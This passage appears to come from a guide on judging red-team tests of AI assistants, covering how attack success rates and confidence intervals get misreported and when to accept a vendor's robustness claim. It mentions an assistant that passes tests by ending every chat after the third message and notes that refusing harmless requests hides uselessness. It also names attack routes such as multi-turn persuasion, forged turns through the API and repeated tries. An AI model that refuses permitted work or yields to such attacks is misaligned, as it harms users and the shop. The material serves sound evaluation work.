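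Testers can easily mistake turns for independent samples. Twenty conversations of five turns produce 100 replies. If all the replies in five conversations are harmful and the rest are safe, the tester has 5 successful attacks in 20, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. Counting them as 25 in 100 gives a narrower interval, from 17.5% to 34.3%. A sample size equal to the number of replies is the sign of this mistake. Running the same request many times causes a similar problem, because the tester learns little about other requests.

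Testers may also report that an attack "succeeded on 80% of requests" when they counted a request as a success if any one of 20 tries worked. The usual sign is that the report doesn't give the number of attempts. In Chouldechova and colleagues' test of 100 harmful prompts, making the model's output more random had little effect on the average success rate for a single attempt, except at the highest settings. But fewer prompts always failed or always succeeded, which helps an attacker who needs only one success in many tries.

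A test through the API can overstate or understate how vulnerable a consumer product is. The API may accept forged turns that the product doesn't, while the product may have memory and tools that the API test left out. Ulurmak and Kurban also note that the weights, system instructions, filters and tools behind a product's name can all change. A report that gives only a model's name therefore probably doesn't identify the system it tested. Replaying a sample of successful and failed attacks in the product would show how well the API results apply to it.

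Readers can't tell a careful system from a useless one unless they know how many harmless requests it refused. For example, an assistant that ended every chat after the third message would pass any test in which the forbidden request comes in the fifth turn.

### Accepting or rejecting a claim of robustness

A claim of robustness has to specify the forbidden outcome, the attacker's position and the attacker's budget. "Visitors can't talk the assistant into an unauthorized discount within five turns" is specific enough to test. Before testing, the shop also has to decide what attack success rate it can tolerate, say 5%, and how many permitted requests the assistant may refuse.

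- **Accept** the claim if the whole interval lies below 5% in every condition available to that attacker, and the assistant refuses few enough permitted requests. If the payment log shows no unauthorized codes in 100 conversations, the interval's upper limit is 3.7%, so that condition passes.
- **Reject** it if the whole interval lies above 5% in any condition. The corrected 23.5%, with an interval from 13% to 35%, is a clear failure.
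- **Treat it as unproven** if the interval includes 5%. The corrected 3.5% looks acceptable, but the true rate could be as high as 13%, so the shop needs more conversations and more labeled failures.

To bring the upper limit below 1%, the shop would need a much larger test, with more than 380 conversations and no successes. If a vendor claims that something can't happen, one verified success is enough to reject the claim.

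These rules apply only if the attackers had a fair chance to succeed. Ulurmak and Kurban want defenses tested on attacks that the developers didn't use and on attacks redesigned to get around the defenses. A vendor that tested just a fixed list of old prompts has shown only that its system resists those prompts. The shop should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model or the shop changes its instructions, filters or tools.
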